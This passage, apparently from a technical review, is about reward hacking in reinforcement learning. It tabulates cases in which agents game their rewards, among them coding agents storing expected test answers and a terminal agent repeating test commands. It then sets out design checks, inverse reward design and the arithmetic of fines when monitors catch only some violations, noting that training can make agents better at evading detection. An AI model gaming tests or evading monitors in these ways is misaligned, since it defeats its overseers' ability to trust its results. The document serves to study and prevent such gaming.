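| Case | Part of the reward at fault | Exploit | Repair | Did anyone test the repair? |
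|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot | Sensor that counts squares without visible dirt | Covers dirt with a rug | Penalty for covering, plus demonstrations | Yes, in one room layout |
| Bicycle | Bonus for progress, no deduction for retreat | Rides in circles | Potential-based shaping | Proved, and tested in grid worlds |
| CoastRunners boat | Points for targets that reappear | Circles in a lagoon | Imitation or human ratings | OpenAI only proposed it |
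| AI wolf | Step cost, with a small fine for dying | Runs into a rock | More training | Yes, it worked |
| Imitating robot arm | Learned reward that is always positive | Never finishes | Learned reward for the time after the end | Yes, in simulation |
| Household robot | Bonus for each pickup | Could drop and lift an object repeatedly | Locked gripper | Only a partial lock, in a later simulator |
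| Brick-stacking arm | Height as a sign of a grasp | Flips the brick | Smoother stage rewards, or practice from later stages | Yes, in simulation |
| Care robot | Distance from dummy to wheelchair | Throws the dummy | Payment only while the robot holds it close | Yes, together with two other changes |
| Traffic controller | Average speed instead of commute time | Stops cars on the ramp | Penalty for unusual behaviour | Yes, but tuned with the true reward |
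| Mathematics model | Sum of step scores | Plans without solving | Return set by the weakest step | Yes, but it only delayed gaming |
| Terminal agent | Judge's verdict on each stage | Repeats a test command | Fines for six known tricks | Yes, in one training run |
| Coding agent | Tests of single features | Stores the expected answers | Tests that combine features | Yes, with mixed results |

Most of the repairs that researchers tested stopped the exploit they targeted, but the agent may still have had others. Under the weakest-step rule, for example, the mathematics model eventually learned to give empty replies.

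The table also makes gaming look more common than it is, because researchers write about the exploits they notice. Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards, and four did no harm as the networks grew.

### Why stronger agents game more in one study and less in another

Pan and colleagues' larger networks gamed the traffic reward more, while in *SpecBench* weaker models had the larger gaps between visible and held-out tests.

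Suppose an agent succeeds at honest work with probability h and then earns H points, and succeeds at an exploit with probability x and then earns X. If failure earns nothing, the exploit pays better when

xX > hH.

In the traffic task, X was larger than H. More capability mainly raised x, because small networks failed to find the exploit. In *SpecBench*, honest work and stored answers can earn the same score. Even weak models could pass the visible tests, so more capability mainly raised h.

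This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits Thaman's finding that all 13 models used more exploits when the honest solution became harder. If it is right, strong coding agents will again tend to game the tests when a test contains a mistake, because then no honest program can pass. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) studied such tests. When agents had a tool for reporting the defect and a policy against gaming, they gamed the tests significantly less.

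Clear instructions can also help. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), one sentence stating which instruction had priority cut cheating from 88 percent to zero in the five models that had cheated. But strict instructions backfired with some of Kouremetis's models, so a designer shouldn't rely on wording alone.

### Comparing returns before training

A designer can catch several of these faults on paper. The method is to write down an honest trajectory, a lazy one and a gaming one, where a trajectory is everything that happens in one episode, and to calculate the return of each. For the cup robot, with a limit of 400 steps and no discounting, the results are:

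| Trajectory | Bonus for every lift | Bonus taken back when the robot puts the cup down |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: delivers the cup at step 40 | 24.60 | 19.60 |
| Lazy: stands still for 400 steps | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| Gaming: lifts and lowers the cup until time runs out | 951.00 | −4.00 |

The designer should use the full episode length and the discount factor planned for training, because either can change how the trajectories rank, as happened with the racing boat. A lazy trajectory would also have revealed the problem with the collision term as printed in Habitat 2.0.

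Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned such comparisons into eight sanity checks. They applied them to rewards from 19 publications on self-driving cars and examined ten of these closely. For nine of the ten, they could compare a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashed a higher return.

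A further check measures how much risk a reward accepts. The designer finds the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the return. Suppose a 10-kilometre trip earns 100 points, a crash halfway costs 50 and parking earns 0. Then p is 1/3, so the reward accepts two crashes for every safe arrival, or one crash per 10 kilometres driven. To demand a million kilometres between crashes, the designer would have to charge about 10 million points for a crash.

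Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17, based on Knox and colleagues' rough estimate of that driver's crash rate.

A very large crash penalty creates the quitting problem, because an agent that can't yet drive well earns the most reward by staying parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually during training until it reaches its true value. With the gradual increase, the designer treats the lower penalty as temporary shaping and leaves the task definition unchanged.

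They also found shaping in at least 13 of the 19 publications, often as a rule of thumb about how to drive. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. They examined eight of these papers closely, and none separated the shaping from the true reward or offered any guarantee that it was safe. They advise rewarding outcomes and keeping any hints about how to achieve them in a separate term.

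These checks cover only the trajectories a designer thinks of. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that in a domain as complex as driving, nobody can check by hand whether a reward encourages undesired behaviour. Knox and colleagues recommend taking an episode in which the trained agent misbehaved, changing it just enough to remove the misbehaviour, and comparing the two returns. If the original earns more, the reward probably has a loophole.

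A program can make many such comparisons at once. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well a reward's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. The paper warns that the metric can mislead a designer if the person's stated preferences don't match what they want.

### Tuning a reward by trial and error

Most designers instead write a reward, train an agent, look at the result and adjust the numbers. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey in which 22 of 24 experts said they had designed their latest reward this way.

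Booth and colleagues studied the consequences in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's goal is to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

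They compared 5,196 such rewards under different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. The rankings were largely uncorrelated across these setups, so a reward that worked very well in one could do badly in another. They then asked 30 experts to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. Of the experts, 68 percent produced an overfitted reward, one that suited their own algorithm or settings but not others.

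In addition, 53 percent wrote a reward whose best policy was not the one they wanted. The experts tended to score each situation by how good it was, while the algorithm adds the scores up over time. Suppose an expert ranks the situations in a sensible-looking order, with 1 point per step for being fed, 0.8 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being thirsty. If the food and water are six moves apart, an agent that walks between them would earn at most 0.67 points per step, and one that stays at the water would earn about 0.72, by a rough calculation. The agent therefore stays at the water and goes hungry, for the same reason that the cup robot hovered near the shelf.

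A designer can reduce overfitting by choosing a separate measure of success before tuning the reward, and by testing the final reward with a second algorithm and discount factor. The study used a very simple task, so its percentages may not carry over to robots or language models. But experts overfit a reward with only four numbers, so they would probably also overfit one with many more.

### Choosing a repair

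If an agent can collect a bonus repeatedly, the designer can define the bonus as the change in a potential function between states, but this doesn't fix any fault in the basic reward. Skalse and colleagues showed that no useful proxy reward is safe for every possible policy, so the designer also needs to fix particular exploits.

If a measurement can improve without the intended act, the designer can gate the reward, which clearly helped in *Humanoid Horizon*. But the gate also relies on a measurement, and the agent may be able to fool that one.

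If a task never requires a certain action, blocking that action is often simpler than penalizing it. Thaman's restrictions removed most exploits with almost no loss of task success. However, this approach protects only the parts of the environment that the designer thought to restrict.

Finally, the designer needs evidence of success that the agent can't optimise. Held-out tests revealed the useless compiler in *SpecBench*, but they may add little on short programs, which have few combinations of features to test. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents on contest-style programming problems. A language model judge was very good at recognising clear cases of gaming, and held-out tests improved detection only minimally.

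### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires less of the designer. The agent treats the written reward as evidence about the intended one and considers which environments the designer had in mind.

The program considers many candidates for the true reward. For each candidate, it calculates how well the behaviour that the written reward produces would score in the original environment. The better the score, the more likely a designer with that goal would have written that reward:

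P(written reward | true reward) ∝ e^(β × J),

where J is the true return of that behaviour and β describes how carefully the designer chooses. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each candidate.

Suppose a designer subtracts 1 point from a delivery robot's reward for each step and tests the robot in a yard of grass and gravel. A second yard has a flower bed, and crossing it saves four steps. The written reward gives flowers no value, so an ordinary agent tramples them. Inverse reward design treats "flowers don't matter" and "trampling flowers loses 100 points" as equally good explanations of the written reward, because the first yard had no flowers. If both were equally likely beforehand, crossing loses 50 points on average and saves 4, so the robot goes around.

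The method makes a robot cautious about anything new, including harmless things. It also assumes that the written reward works well where the designer tested it. Booth and colleagues' study weakens that assumption, even though they see the study as support for the idea that experts write rewards as rough hints. About half of the experts' rewards made the wrong policy optimal in the task they were written for. In the bicycle case, the method would treat the circling as evidence of what the designers wanted.

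Later work extends the idea to several environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the program infers a distribution over the true reward from all of them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) also lets the program choose which environment to show the designer next. One useful choice was a nearly empty road with two other cars, which looked easy but where the self-driving car crashed. With a simulated designer, this method recovered better rewards than choosing environments at random or by apparent difficulty. A real designer may be less consistent.

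### Reward machines

A reward machine, an idea that Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides a task into explicit stages. Certain events move the task from one stage to another, and each move has its own reward. The agent can observe the current stage. The cup task might have this machine:

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on the table | Gripper lifts the cup | Cup in the gripper | 5 |
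| Cup in the gripper | Robot puts the cup back | Cup on the table | −5 |
| Cup in the gripper | Robot sets the cup on the shelf | Finished | 15 |

The stages provide the memory that many tasks need. Unlike the robot in Habitat 2.0, the agent doesn't have to infer which stage it is in.

The machine also makes loops easier to check. Its only loop is lifting the cup and putting it back, and the rewards around that loop add up to zero without discounting. Any rewards the designer adds within a stage need a separate check.

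A reward machine is only as reliable as the program that detects its events. The arm that flipped the brick would have moved to the "grasped" stage without grasping anything. Wang and colleagues' 2026 terminal agents worked in similar stages, and some of them fooled the judge.

### Penalties for side effects

A written reward leaves out most of what people care about, and an agent has no reason to protect what the reward omits. One remedy is to add a general penalty for changing the environment, but Knox and colleagues note that such a penalty can have the same problems as reward shaping.

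The hard part is choosing what to compare the environment with. In 2018, Krakovna and other DeepMind researchers described how two obvious choices go wrong.

Suppose a household robot loses 2 points for every object that differs from how it was at the start. If someone moves a vase to the table, the robot can avoid losing 2 points by moving it back. The penalty therefore gives the robot a reason to undo or prevent changes that people make to objects.

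The designer could instead compare the home with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for catching a falling vase. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a side effect. The robot can collect its 10 points and then smash the vase to avoid the penalty.

Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes the reason to smash the vase. But some harm appears only later, such as when a robot leaves a pan on a hot stove. The designer then needs a model that predicts the later effects of each action, and the agent may exploit errors in that model.

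Mirakhor and colleagues' penalty for moving correctly placed objects avoided much of this because nobody else was moving things, but in a busy home other people usually do.

### Rewards written by language models

Many researchers now have a language model write the reward. The model reads a description of the task, and often the simulator's code, and writes several rewards as short programs. A training program trains an agent on each, and the language model revises the best reward based on the results. In one round of Eureka, a well-known example, a model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button. Training with the best reward led to success in 89 percent of attempts, while training with the worst led to no successes.

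*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six such methods on simulated robots and tested 30 possible improvements, of which only four clearly helped. These methods also rely on trial and error, with a program doing the tuning. Improvements that worked in one setup often failed to carry over to others, much like the experts' rewards in Booth's study.

High scores did not always mean good behaviour. One simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. In tests of walking and crawling, 9 of 67 trained agents earned more than 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and human raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand that scored about as well by hopping backwards or rocking in place. The problem was therefore the benchmark's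 reward, and a better search for high scores would not have fixed it.

Some methods have a second model judge videos of the agent, so they don't need the benchmark's score. But force and speed are hard to see on video. Human ratings of whether the robot completed its task correlated well with the benchmark for simple arm movements (0.78), but poorly for care tasks (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). The researchers recommend also giving the judge measurements such as speed. The human study had only two raters, both authors on the paper, though the strangest behaviour needs little interpretation.

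*Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports gaming in 10.4 percent of the rewards that Eureka produced across 20 tasks, and in 4.7 percent of those from a newer method, URDP. In one task, a robot hand had to open a pair of scissors. The language model wrote a reward that gave points for keeping them open, so the hand held them slightly open and collected points without finishing the task.

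To fix this, the team trains agents on many rewards with different weights and learns which terms cause success. The language model then drops the other terms before any training on a new task. This method matched the best trial-and-error methods on unfamiliar hand tasks, but it first needs data from related tasks.

Language models make rewards easier to write, so designers can test more of them, but they still need to check those rewards against the honest, lazy and gaming trajectories. Calculating the reward with the scissors held slightly open would have exposed its flaw before training.

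### Fines when detection is imperfect

A fine works only if it makes breaking the rule no longer worthwhile. Economists call rules incentive compatible when honest behaviour is in everyone's interest. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats reward design as the same problem with a single agent, where incentive compatibility means that reward hacking is not in the agent's interest.

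Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, applies this idea to agents that earn a reward for completing a mission and lose points when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Let V be the average mission reward if the agent breaks the rule and R the average if it respects the rule. If the fine is F and the monitor detects a violation with probability q, the fine deters the agent only if

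qF > V − R.

With V = 10, R = 4 and F = 20, the monitor has to catch more than 30 percent of violations. If it catches 20 percent, breaking the rule still earns 6 points on average, compared with 4 for respecting it.

The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) includes some models in which the inspector responds to a higher fine by checking less often, and violations don't fall at all.

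Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested penalties on a language model learning to solve programming problems. The model earned 3.5 points for passing a check that used few resources but that it could game, and 0.5 for a program that ran but failed. If a check that used more resources exposed a gamed solution, the model earned −2.5 instead, 6 points less than if it had not been caught.

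If honest work succeeds with probability s, it earns 0.5 + 3s on average. A gamed solution that always passes the cheap check earns 3.5 − 6q. The fine therefore deters gaming if q > (1 − s)/2:

| Chance that honest work succeeds | Detection rate needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 25% | 37.5% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 5% |

Checking a random third of the passing solutions is therefore enough only if honest work succeeds more than about a third of the time. In the experiments, checking a third did not prevent gaming, which rose from about a quarter of all attempts to between 46 and 56 percent, about the same as without these checks.

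A designer can achieve more with the same number of checks by choosing them well. Li and colleagues used GRPO with 16 attempts at each problem, so a gamed solution gets the most credit when few of the other attempts pass. It scores 3.75 standard deviations above the group's average if it is the only one that passes, compared with 0.56 if twelve of the 16 pass. When they checked the groups with the fewest passes first, gaming nearly disappeared within about ten training steps in all three runs. This took about half as many checks as random selection, because there were soon fewer gamed solutions to check.

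Targeted checks of a fifth of the passing solutions were also enough, but a tenth was too few. With a tenth, a much larger fine held gaming down for a while, but gaming later rose again to about 45 percent. Without a fine, when a caught solution earned the same as an honest failure, some gaming survived even though every passing solution was checked.

The models were small, most runs lasted only 40 training steps, and the expensive check was assumed to be reliable. A less accurate monitor also wrongly fines honest agents with some probability f. The condition then becomes (q − f)F > V − R, so false alarms weaken the fine. *Steering RL Training* reports that less accurate monitors could still curb reward hacking, but that lower accuracy was associated with worse programming.

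A designer can also make honest work earn more reward. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studied models that could either attempt an answer that a program checks or give a verdict that nobody checks. After training settled, the result depended mainly on whether the reward for passing the check, multiplied by the model's success rate, exceeded the reward for the unchecked verdict. If the model succeeds 40 percent of the time and the verdict earns 0.5 points, passing the check has to earn more than 1.25 points. The study recommends setting a high reward for checked answers at first and reducing it later, because the model's success rate can improve with practice.

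Baum is less optimistic. Training can make an agent better at avoiding detection, which lowers q, so a fine that was large enough at the start may become too small. The agent then comes to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than as evidence of what people want. Training it separately to respect the rules may not be enough if it can tell that training apart from its ordinary tasks.

Baum thinks better monitors help but lead to a contest that people may have to win every time if the agent is capable enough of causing major harm. Baum argues for methods under which more training makes an agent safer. The analysis shows what such rewards favour, but not how often agents trained on them will break the rules.
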